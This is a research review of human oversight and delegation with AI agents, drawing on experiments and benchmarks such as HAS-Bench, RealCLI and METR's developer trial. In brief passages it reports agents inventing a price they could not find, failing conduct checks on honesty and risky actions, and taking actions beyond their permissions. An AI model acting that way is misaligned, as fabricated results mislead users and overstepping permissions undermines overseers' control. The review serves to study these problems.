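He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps helps when the AI's advice is misleading. Their results on the three claims with wrong advice support this only in part. On a claim about an insect species, 26% of the people who judged each step got the answer right, against 9% of the control group. On a claim about a group of emigrants the figures were 63% and 59%, and on one about a luxury travel company they were 15% and 33%. Across the three claims, the two groups did about equally well. The step-by-step group did better only than the people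 who saw the AI's steps without first judging the sub-facts themselves. Seeing the steps made people repeat more of the AI's errors, and working through them removed that effect.

Judging each step first also made people reject good advice. Accuracy fell most on a true claim about a Wampanoag chief's wartime service in the navy, where the excerpts neither confirmed nor refuted one of the sub-facts. The AI was right about this claim, as were 80% of the control group but only 50% of those who had judged each step. On a false claim with the same problem, accuracy hardly differed (87% against 84%). People who fail to confirm a sub-fact may lean towards answering "false", which is a mistake only if the claim is true.

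### Whether good steps add up

Among people who judged each step, those with a higher AR-Intermediate also tended to do better on the claims as a whole (rank correlation 0.48). He and colleagues then split these people in half by AR-Intermediate. The upper half got 70% of the claims right and the lower half 58%. RAIR was 0.59 in the upper half and 0.41 in the lower, while RSR hardly differed.

This split doesn't show that better steps cause better verdicts. The researchers sorted people after the fact, by how well they had done. Careful readers will judge both the sub-facts and the claims better, even if one has no effect on the other. The upper half also contains more people who didn't have to rate excerpts, which was tiring, since that group had the higher AR-Intermediate. The upper half only matched the unsorted control group, whose better half would presumably have scored above 0.71.

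The experiment asked one group to rate the excerpts, which was meant to make them look harder at each step. This lowered their accuracy on both the sub-facts and the claims. Worse judgements of the sub-facts may have caused worse verdicts on the claims, but the extra work could also have lowered accuracy on each separately, and people in that group reported more mental load. A proper test would improve the step judgements of a randomly chosen group, for instance by giving them clearer excerpts, and then compare their verdicts with those of the other participants.

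Step scores and overall scores also differ for an arithmetic reason. Suppose a person judges each sub-fact correctly 73% of the time, the average in the experiment, with independent errors, and calls a claim true only if all three sub-facts look true. They judge a true claim correctly only if they get all three sub-facts right, which happens 39% of the time (0.73³). They wrongly accept a claim with one false sub-fact only if they accept all three, which happens 14% of the time (0.73² × 0.27). They therefore judge such false claims correctly 86% of the time, though in more than half of those cases at least one of their three judgements is wrong.

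The same skill at each step therefore gives 39% or 86%, depending on how the steps combine. Most delegated work resembles the true claim. For example, a password reset works only if the storage, the link and the page all work.

### Stepping in at the plan or at the execution

The fact-checking experiment used only claims that the AI had split correctly, but an agent's plan can be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated the plan from its execution in an experiment with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each step into one action, such as a booking, in a simulated environment.

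About half of the participants could add, delete, reword or split steps of the plan, and the others had to accept it. Independently of this split, about half checked each action before it ran and could correct or replace it, while for the others the agent ran without stopping. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct, allowing for harmless extra actions such as an additional flight search.

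| Task | Agent's own plan (1–5) | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
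| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The last four columns give the share of correct results. The averages do not differ significantly, but the results for some tasks do. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few people did. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check and correct the agent's actions, the success rate rose from about 5% to only about 23%. In the alarm task, the agent needed no help, and editing the plan made the results worse.

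No single level of involvement was best for every task. Taking the best level for each task gives an average of 60% correct, against 54% for leaving the agent alone and 56% for checking everything. The difference is a rough estimate of what good choices about involvement could add here, and it is probably too high, since picking the best of four noisy figures favours lucky ones. Participants did not choose their level of involvement, because the researchers assigned it. Checking everything produced two more correct results in every hundred than leaving the agent alone, but it took longer, and the researchers paid that group for ten minutes on top of an estimated thirty.

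The paper also analyses the effect of checking actions after excluding cases where a participant's edits had made the plan worse. The success rate with both kinds of involvement then rises to 58%. This exclusion isolates the execution stage, but it also leaves out some of the harm that involvement caused.

He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome. Their measure, calibrated trust, counts an answer as good if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in every condition. A person who trusted every plan would also score 0.50, since three of the six original plans were rated 5. On the three flawed plans, 3% to 27% of people, depending on the condition, gave a good answer.

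The measure uses the plan's rating in place of the outcome, but the two often don't match. With no involvement, 79% of people trusted the credit card plan, which produced the right result 78% of the time, yet the measure counts them as wrong because the plan was rated 3. For the trip to Japan, 81% trusted the plan and the measure counts them as right, although the plan produced the right result only 6% of the time.

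Across all conditions, plans rated 1 or 2 worked 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for those rated 3 or 4 and 67% for those rated 5. Perfect plans did only slightly better than mediocre ones because the agent often failed later. In nearly all of the failures with a perfect plan, the agent either filled in a wrong detail or produced no valid action. An accurate judgement of an early step can therefore still be a poor prediction of the result.

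### Reading an agent's steps

Both experiments gave people a list of steps to judge, but an agent can also leave out a step or make an unstated assumption, which gives people nothing on the list to reject. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw this in the first of three small studies of an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm had it work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent made up a youth price it could not find. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

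In the second study, twelve people judged whether finished answers were correct. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the questions may explain part of the gap. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or resembled what they would have done. They were checking whether each step made sense, which is a weaker test than checking whether it was done correctly.

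The third study tested an improved interface on another twelve people. They found errors faster than users of the old interface, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar test with programming. Each of 36 people obtained six short Python functions from a coding agent. Two of the functions were correct, two had a fault that the automatic checks flagged, and two had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. People fixed 28 of the 71 unflagged faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

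The paper separates three things that can differ a great deal: what people thought of their own checking, what they did, and whether they fixed the fault. People were almost equally confident whether or not they had found the fault. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide, but only when compared within one person. People were more likely to have caught the fault when they felt more thorough than usual, but those who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than others.

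The experiment also suggests that checks on successive pieces of work affect one another. People caught 12 of 24 unflagged faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, reviewers don't have the fixed catch rate that the formal models assume. Instead, their catch rate rises after a visible failure and soon falls again, so testing them on separate pieces of work wouldn't show how well they review a long project. The catch rate also depended on the fault, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

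### What carries over to longer work

All these scores need a correct answer for every step. The researchers had these answers because they had chosen the claims, written out the right actions or planted the faults, but a developer who divides a password reset into steps does not. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points to a further problem with open-ended tasks. A single round of conversation may have no direct connection to the final result, so even a perfect judge could not mark it right or wrong.

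One study of mouse and keyboard activity found that people who relied too much on the model tended to skim its response and paste in the whole text, while others read the task closely at the start and worked more independently once they had checked the response. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the unflagged fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. But the 10.8 minutes presumably include time spent repairing the fault, so part of the difference is a result of finding it. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable ways to tell good reviews from bad ones.

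When a task has no answer key, another option is to ask the delegator. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) classified an agent's 18 actions in advance, 11 as required by the task and 7 as excessive. These labels support two scores much like RAIR and RSR, the share of required actions that people allowed and the share of excessive actions that they stopped. The researchers also showed each person the actions that had run and asked whether the person was fine with each one. A real project could use that question without an answer key, though it would miss faults that the person doesn't recognise.

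The tasks were also short, and their parts mostly did not depend on each other. He et al. estimated two to three minutes per claim and acknowledge that their sub-facts were largely independent, so a mistake on one generally could not make the next harder. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people spent 70 to 171 minutes on eight questions that came with a possibly faulty plan for several agents. That is closer to real work, but still far from a project whose faults appear weeks later.

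Crowd workers with a bonus of five pence for each correct answer have little reason to check carefully, and mistakes don't affect them later. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Skill seems to matter. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the unflagged faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. A maintainer who knows the code base might do better still, or might skip the check because the agent has usually been right.

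The two experiments from 2025 used GPT-3.5, since superseded, to write the plans and split the claims. Current agents would probably handle the alarm and the currency exchange without help, so the success rates and the value of stepping in at a particular point are a poor guide to them. People's tendency to accept work that looks plausible depends less on the model, since it appeared again in 2026 with faults that researchers had planted. Better agents could make it stronger. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people described checking less once an AI had done well several times. The experiment then gave participants a faulty function four times out of six, so they had far more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent rarely fails.

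## Benchmarks of shared and delegated work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Most agent benchmarks give the agent one instruction and grade the result. In others, a real or simulated person works alongside the agent, or a lead model passes parts of the work to other models. The tasks are mostly longer than those in the laboratory experiments, and researchers can repeat any run that doesn't involve a real person as often as their budget allows. To measure delegation quality, though, a benchmark's score has to change when only the division of work changes.

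### Working with the agent or leaving it alone

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared workspace in which a person and an agent can both act and send messages at any time. Together they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the user and gets hidden information about what that user knows and wants. In the real version, 99 people who needed such work done or knew the field took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task.

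Users then compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from the original request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections. These figures are rough because there were 50 sessions per task, and the 95% interval for the related-work sections runs from 53% to 79%. The comparison doesn't show whether users would have done as well alone, since nobody did the task without an agent, and it doesn't account for the time they spent.

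In the simulated version, Shao and colleagues scored quality only for sessions that produced a result within 30 steps, and reported the share that did so as the delivery rate. When GPT-4o planned trips alone, it delivered 87.3% of the plans, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. The best collaborative version delivered 73.5%, with an average of 0.667. Counting missing plans as zero reverses the ranking, with 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.49 for the collaboration. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaboration still scores higher when missing plans count as zero, at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

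The paper also scores how evenly the two sides share the initiative. A language model marks the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding, and with p<sub>i</sub> as party i's share of them and N as the number of parties,

$$H_{\text{init}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log_N p_i$$

Initiative entropy is 1 when both sides take the initiative equally often and 0 when one side never does. The score is 0.47 if either the person or the agent sends nine of every ten messages that take the initiative. A more even split is not clearly better. Real users were happiest with data analysis (4.06 out of 5), where the entropy was 0.74, and less happy with travel planning (3.78), where it was 0.88.

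### How much the person takes part

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, vary the person's involvement on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the user and also judges the results. The scale has five levels, from A1, where the agent works alone, to A5, where the person drives the work throughout. The main comparison is between A1 and A3, an equal partnership. It yields two measures:

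$$\text{rescue rate}=\frac{\text{tasks that fail at A1 and pass at A3}}{\text{tasks that fail at A1}},\qquad \text{intervention rate}=\frac{\text{human steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the rescue rate averaged 28.1% over the six domains and reached 65.4% on the research tasks. But the rescue rate leaves out tasks that the agent passes alone and fails with a user. The paper's pass rates and rescue rates are enough to work out how many there were:

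| Domain | Tasks | Passed alone | Passed with user | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |

In the airline tasks, the rescue rate is 7.7%, although the user's involvement did more harm than good. Over all domains, involvement turned 73 of 307 failures into successes (24%) and 22 of 90 successes into failures (also 24%). If both rates stayed at 24%, involving the user would help only while the agent failed more than half of its tasks alone. The rescue rate should therefore be reported with the rate of broken successes, for the same reason that RAIR should be reported with RSR. Both counts also include some changes due to chance, because each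 task ran only once at each level, and some failures would have become successes if the agent had tried again alone.

The intervention rate counts the person's steps but not the time they took, and it doesn't show which parts of the work the person did. Wu and colleagues found that higher intervention rates did not go with larger gains. When a user worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on coding tasks, the user took 41.4% of the steps, but the two passed no more tasks than the model did alone. The paper also reports two different rates for GPT-4.1 at the same level (32.2% and 22% on coding, 19.9% and 7% on research), so small differences in this measure mean little.

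Moving from A3 to A4, where the person is supposed to lead, turned another 27 coding and research tasks from failures into successes, but turned 13 from successes into failures. In those 13, the agent had received information too early, or information that was redundant or distracting. However, the simulated user at A4 only sent prepared information at a fixed point, which is far from leading the work.

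Another experiment tested three kinds of involvement, separately and together: answering the agent's questions, commenting on its drafts, and approving its actions. On tasks with a hidden requirement, answering questions turned 29% of failures into successes, commenting 17%, and all three kinds together 21%. On tasks where some actions needed permission, approving actions prevented every unauthorised one, while only 51% of tasks were free of unauthorised actions when answering questions was the only involvement. In five of the six groups of tasks, the best single kind did better than all three together, though some gaps are small. The best kind of involvement therefore depends on the task, much as it did when people edited an agent's plans and actions in the laboratory.

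### When the agent already knows what the user wants

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each of 101 tasks in two modes. The agent always works through a command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer. In one mode, it gets the complete specification at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the specification piece by piece, changes requirements along the way and sometimes sets traps, such as asking the agent to bundle up sensitive files. The same automatic check of the final state decides whether the task is done in both modes. The paper covers 33 configurations, combining 11 models with three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands.

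In the Claude Code harness, the average pass rate was 46.8% with the user and 47.4% without. The user's involvement turned 17.9% of runs from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure.

This looks very different from the rise from 90 to 141 passes in HAS-Bench. The models and tasks differ, but so does the information the agent has when it works alone. In 221 of the 397 HAS-Bench tasks, the main difficulty is a missing fact or an unstated constraint, which the simulated user can supply. An autonomous agent in RealCLI already has all of this information. Part of the measured benefit of collaboration may therefore come from filling in an incomplete request. A developer who wrote down every requirement for the password reset before handing it over might get much of the same benefit, although neither benchmark counts the time this takes.

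Liu and colleagues score the agent's conduct separately from the result. Their five dimensions are how clearly the agent shows its plans and progress, how well it accepts redirection, whether it checks its work and recovers from failures, whether it is honest about risks and limits, and whether it leaves risky actions to the user. With s as the score on each dimension and R as the share of tasks passed with the user,

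$$S=\tfrac{1}{5}\,(s_U+s_S+s_{OR}+s_{TC}+s_{SR}),\qquad J=R\times S$$

The highest joint score, J, was 37.6%, for Claude Opus 5 in the Terminus-2 harness (a 62.4% pass rate × a 60.2% conduct score). GPT-5.6 Sol passed 49.5% of the tasks in the Codex harness but scored 17.1% on conduct, for a joint score of 8.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed between 54.5% and 62.4% of the tasks in each of the three harnesses, but its conduct score was 53.5% in one and 14.6% in another.

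Some of that swing probably comes from how the score works. For each type of situation, an agent gets a point only if it meets every requirement in at least 75% of the tasks where that situation arises. An agent that does so in 74% gets no point, so two agents that behave almost identically can get very different scores. However, the gap between results and conduct doesn't depend on this cut-off. Among the runs that completed the task with a user, 91.0% failed at least one conduct check. Agents handled 98.8% of the situations in which the user changed the requirements several times in a row, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% of the situations that tested this.

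J also isn't the share of tasks that an agent both completed and handled well, because it multiplies two averages. If the 91.0% applies at the average pass rate of 46.8%, only about 4% of runs completed the task and passed every check.

When someone is deciding what to delegate, these scores can help them judge how much supervision an agent needs. If an agent drops earlier constraints, its work needs a deeper review. The scores don't measure whether the user was right to hand over the task, because the user is a script that doesn't make that decision.

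### Professionals at their own work

In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations for about 115 hours. The participants brought 100 problems from their own jobs, planned at least five steps for each, and worked with Claude and any other AI tools they liked. Annotators marked 692 agent outputs, of which the professionals used 456 unchanged (65.9%), changed 132 (19.1%) and rejected 104 (15.0%). The paper uses the first two shares, called the adoption rate and the modification rate, to measure how much of the agent's work people keep. Legal workers changed 41% of outputs, about twice the rate in any other field.

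A high adoption rate can mean that the agent's work was good or that the professional barely checked it. The recordings can't distinguish these cases because the same professionals rated the output's quality, and work with faults they overlooked would still count as adopted. Also, no one did the same problem without the agent.

The recordings show who did what, and when, in much more detail than a single rating of a whole session. They also make it possible to measure some rework in minutes. One architect kept the zoning from a room layout Claude had made but spent about 14 minutes rebuilding the walls in a design program, which chat logs would have missed. Adding up this time for all 132 modified outputs would give the repair time that GDPval lacks.

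Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the annotators. Given a recording that ended when the agent delivered its output, models forecast whether the person would adopt, change or reject it. The forecasts were scored by F1, a combination of precision and recall, averaged over the three responses so that ignoring the rarer ones lowers a model's score. Always guessing "adopt" scores 0.265. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.513, though on only half of the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.492. Even with access to the person's response, the best model scored 0.713. Forecasts of how satisfied people were correlated weakly with the real ratings (at best 0.38). For now, a company couldn't rely on an automatic monitor to identify which delegated work its staff had found useful.

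### What a simulated user leaves out

A simulated user can spend as many steps as the benchmark allows and never gets tired or bored. More importantly, it often holds the information the agent is missing, so it doesn't have to work out what is wrong with a draft. Real reviewers have to find the faults themselves, and in the laboratory experiments they overlooked many. Simulated sessions therefore can't provide the review time or the catch rate required by the formal models.

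Simulated users can reproduce some of what goes wrong in conversations with real users. Shao and colleagues labelled 150 real and 150 simulated sessions with 26 types of error, and the types ranked similarly by frequency in both (rank correlation 0.80). The simulated sessions differed mainly in having more communication failures (80% against 65%) and fewer cases where the agent misjudged the limits of its tools and surroundings (13% against 28%). All 150 real sessions produced a result, whereas the same type of agent with a simulated user produced one between 73.5% and 97.0% of the time, depending on the task. Shao and colleagues attribute this difference to people's efforts to get the task finished. Real users also took 21% to 32% of their actions directly in the workspace instead of telling the agent what to do.

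A simulated user's personality can matter as much as how involved the user is. Wu and colleagues gave the user three personalities in each domain while keeping the task, the agent and the user's information the same. On coding tasks, the pass rate differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst personalities, more than the 13.0 points that GPT-4.1 gained from having a user at all.

The forecasts in Kolab are another reason to doubt simulated users. Forecasting a person's response from a recording differs from playing that person, but both require knowing what the person would accept, and the models often got this wrong. In several HAS-Bench experiments, GPT-4.1 was the user, the judge and the agent, so all three may have missed the same problems.

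### Models that delegate to other models

In the benchmarks so far, researchers or human participants decided how to divide the work. When a lead model delegates to other models, researchers can measure its decisions directly and run the same task without delegation.

Ding and colleagues compare a lead model's hand-overs with the annotators' plans in MS-Eval. They also run the same model without helpers and compare success, steps and cost. With v as the measured value for each set-up,

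$$U_{\text{success}}=\frac{v_{\text{delegating}}}{v_{\text{delegating}}+v_{\text{alone}}},\qquad U_{\text{steps}},\,U_{\text{cost}}=\frac{v_{\text{alone}}}{v_{\text{delegating}}+v_{\text{alone}}}$$

A value of 50% means that delegating made no difference, and a higher value means that it helped. The index, MSQ, multiplies the average of the three by an F1 score for agreement with the annotators' plan:

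$$\text{MSQ}=F_1\times\tfrac{1}{3}\,(U_{\text{success}}+U_{\text{steps}}+U_{\text{cost}})$$

GLM-5.3 had the highest MSQ, at 24.6%, but its average benefit was 48.0%, slightly worse than working alone. Kimi K3 was the only model that did better on all three measures (success, steps and cost) when it delegated, with an average benefit of 52.6%. Its MSQ was only 17.9% because it delegated much less than the annotators had planned. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that needed no delegation and did worse on all three measures than it did alone.

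The annotators' plans may not be the best ones. Ding and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which followed them closely (F1 of 92.5%). On the tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as it did alone. Its successful runs took about 13% fewer steps but cost about 3.2 times as much. Its average benefit was 42.2%, compared with 43.8% when it used specialised helpers and made its own choices, although these averages cover different sets of tasks. Its MSQ still rose from 20.8% to 39.1%, entirely because it matched the plans. Following the plans mainly makes runs faster but more expensive, which may be worthwhile for a user in a hurry.

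In paired runs across eight models and 166 tasks, the delegating set-up did better than the model alone in 625 cases and worse in 703. But the lead model delegated nothing in 305 of the better cases and 254 of the worse ones. The different instructions or chance must have caused those differences, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of whether a particular hand-over helped.

In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the lead model may not do any of the work itself. It has to split each of 400 problems into subtasks, create helpers, choose a model for each helper and combine their results. The problems range from downloading batches of files to finding the cause of a software failure. Another language model scores how well the lead splits the work (decomposition), assigns it (delegation) and combines the results (aggregation). Lead models usually scored lowest on aggregation.

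The lead in SwarmBench can't keep a subtask for itself, so the benchmark measures how the lead assigns work but not whether it should have delegated at all. With GPT-5.4 as the lead, the average score across the eight problem types was 50.5, compared with 24.4 for the best model working alone. But only the cheaper helper models were tested alone, not GPT-5.4, so the comparison can't separate the value of delegating from the value of using a stronger model.

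One experiment suggests that it helps to know the helpers' strengths and weaknesses. Gao and colleagues gave the lead notes from earlier runs on how to organise the work, small practical tricks, and what each helper model did well or badly. Leaving out the notes on the helpers lowered the results most, by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 for the tricks and 1.2 for the organisation. The human delegators who classified images lacked similar knowledge about themselves. The earlier runs came from the same benchmark, though, so the notes may be less useful for unfamiliar work.

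### A rule for keeping or delegating each subtask

Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, turn such knowledge into an explicit rule. A lead model and a cheaper worker model first complete the same tasks separately. One language model then sorts the steps of both runs into recurring subtasks, such as backend logic or verification, and another judges how well each model did on each subtask, on a scale from 0 to 1. With c as the average cost and d as the lead's quality minus the worker's, each subtask gets three numbers:

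$$\text{Saving}=1-\frac{c_{\text{worker}}}{c_{\text{lead}}},\qquad \text{Risk}=(1-\rho)\,\bar d+\rho\,d_{\max},\qquad D=\delta\,\text{Saving}-(1-\delta)\,\text{Risk}$$

The risk combines the average drop in quality with the largest one, and either counts as zero if the worker did better. The paper weights them equally (ρ = 0.5). The user chooses δ, which sets how much savings matter compared with quality. Under its instructions, the lead should delegate the subtask if D is at least 0.15, keep it if D is −0.15 or less, and otherwise decide case by case. The lead always does the planning and wrapping up itself, and it decides case by case whenever a subtask's scores are uncertain.

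In a test where models built web applications, the worker was 77% cheaper on backend logic and scored 0.19 lower on average. If its largest drop was 0.4, for example, the risk would be 0.295. With δ = 0.10, D is −0.19 and the lead keeps the subtask. With δ = 0.40, D is 0.13 and the lead decides case by case. With δ = 0.75, D is 0.50 and the lead delegates.

The last setting, the lead with the rule, scored highest on both sets of tasks. On ten applications not used to build the rule, it scored 78.5 out of 100 at $0.67 per application. A lead that could delegate as it liked scored 75.6 at $0.59, and the lead alone scored 70.2 at $0.83. On 23 command-line tasks, the lead with the rule passed 60.9%, and the other two settings each passed 54.3%.

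These results provide only limited evidence about choosing the right subtasks. With δ = 0.75, a subtask on which the worker saves more than about 53% qualifies for delegation even at the maximum risk of 1. The worker saved at least 61% on every subtask in the web applications, so the quality scores couldn't affect the outcome. In effect, the rule delegated everything except planning, wrapping up and one uncertain subtask. At the two settings where quality could make a difference, the lead scored 65.4 and 72.9, both below the score of the lead that chose freely.

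On the command-line tasks, the gain over the lead alone is three passes in 46 runs. The lead alone also achieved two of those three when given the list of subtasks as a suggested plan, so part of the benefit may have come from better planning.

Yet delegating nearly everything worked best, even though the worker had outscored the lead on only one of the six subtasks that the rule handed over. This division would score poorly on delegation precision. One possible explanation for the good result is that the subtask scores come from runs in which the worker had to build on its own earlier mistakes, whereas it starts from better material within the lead's plan. Delegating also keeps details out of the lead's limited working memory, and Ding and colleagues credit this effect for 148 runs that succeeded with fewer steps or at lower cost.

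### Testing the choice itself

Suppose the developer of the password reset delegates the link-handling code and builds the page by hand, when the opposite would have been better. A comparison like the one in Collaborative Gym would show this only as a worse overall result, and only if the users noticed the fault. The developer could not make this mistake in HAS-Bench or RealCLI, because researchers decide what the user does. Kolab would record the division of work without marking it as wrong. MS-Eval would mark it down if the annotators had planned a different one. Partial Routing would show that one rule did better than another on average, but not which subtask caused the difference.

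With models, researchers could measure the value of a single hand-over. They could start the same task many times from identical files and change only who writes the link code, the lead in half of the runs and the worker in the other half. The difference in results would be the effect of that choice, including its effect on later steps. Human studies can't do this with the same person, because someone who has built a password reset once will build the next one differently.

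If about half of the runs succeed, such a test needs roughly 390 runs of each version to detect a difference of ten percentage points (with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting it). At $0.70 a run, about the price of one of the web applications, that is around $550 for one subtask. Doing the same for every possible division of ten subtasks would cost about $280,000, so researchers would have to test only the choices that seem to matter most. They would also need a fixed definition of the link code, since a lead model may divide the work differently each time.

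The result would hold only for that lead model and that worker. A developer has different strengths from a lead model, reads code more slowly and spends working hours on review. To make the same comparison for people, researchers have to randomly assign different people to do the work themselves or delegate it.

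## Randomised trials of completion time with coding agents

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people, because one developer can do many tasks, some with AI and some without. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so a difference in completion time reflects the effect of the AI. Completion time is the human time from starting a task to having an acceptable result, including prompting, waiting, review and rework. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025 and began a second that August.

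### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped, but they used small made-up exercises or counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests. These counts can rise without more work getting done, because an AI may write longer code for the same function and a developer may split one change into several pull requests. METR therefore fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew which ones would allow AI, and measured completion time.

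Sixteen experienced developers each listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers split up tasks that would take more than two hours and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Simulated coin flips then determined which tasks allowed AI (136) and which did not (110). When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. After finishing a task, the developer submitted a pull request, made the changes a reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent before and after the review. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

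The trial estimates the percentage change in time:

$$S=\frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI not allowed}]}-1$$

The raw averages differ by 34%, but by chance the coin had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A regression corrects for this. In outline, with T<sub>i</sub> as the time for task i, A<sub>i</sub> as 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F<sub>i</sub> as the forecast without AI,

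$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta A_i+\gamma\log F_i+\varepsilon_i$$

and S is roughly e<sup>β</sup> − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts expected even more: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. They dropped recordings that showed cheating, had long gaps or disagreed with the reported time, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and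 their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. After the pull request went to a reviewer, developers worked for another 15 minutes on average on tasks where they could use AI and another 9 on the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 9% comes to roughly 11 minutes on a two-hour task, far less than the 109 minutes that graders in GDPval took to assess a draft. But these developers worked alongside the tool rather than waiting for one finished product. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and often tried again or gave up. Three quarters reported reading every line of AI code, and all reported having to modify it.

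### What permission to use AI measures

Random assignment determined whether a developer could use AI, but developers chose when to use it and for what. The 19% figure therefore reflects both the tool and the developers' delegation habits.

Suppose four tasks take 120 minutes each by hand. With AI, two of them take 90 minutes each and the other two take 180. A developer who uses AI only on the first two needs 420 minutes, 12.5% less than the 480 minutes by hand. A developer who uses it on all four needs 540 minutes, or 12.5% more. A trial that randomises whether developers may use AI would find a speed-up for the first developer and a slowdown for the second, although both had the same tool.

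The same thing happens inside a task. In the password reset example from the formal models, delegating with a light review saved 30 minutes on the page and lost 35 on the link code. A developer who did both would show up in the trial as five minutes slower, with no sign that one of the two decisions was good. METR's recordings don't separate the two decisions either, because their labels describe activities, such as prompting or testing, and not parts of the feature.

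The trial sets a minimum for the time developers lost through poor choices about when to use AI. A developer who always knew when AI would help, and cared only about time, could not be slower on average for being allowed to use it, because they could choose not to. Compared with the best division of work, these developers therefore lost at least 19% of the time the tasks would have taken without AI. The true loss is larger if AI would have saved time on some tasks or parts of tasks. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led developers to use AI where it slowed them down. Among tasks with labelled recordings where AI was allowed, developers used it on 83.6%.

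Developers may have willingly accepted some of that loss. Several found work with AI less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Others said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was productive, although those who reported normal use were not clearly less slowed down. If delegation is judged only by completion time, a deliberate choice to trade speed for ease counts as an error.

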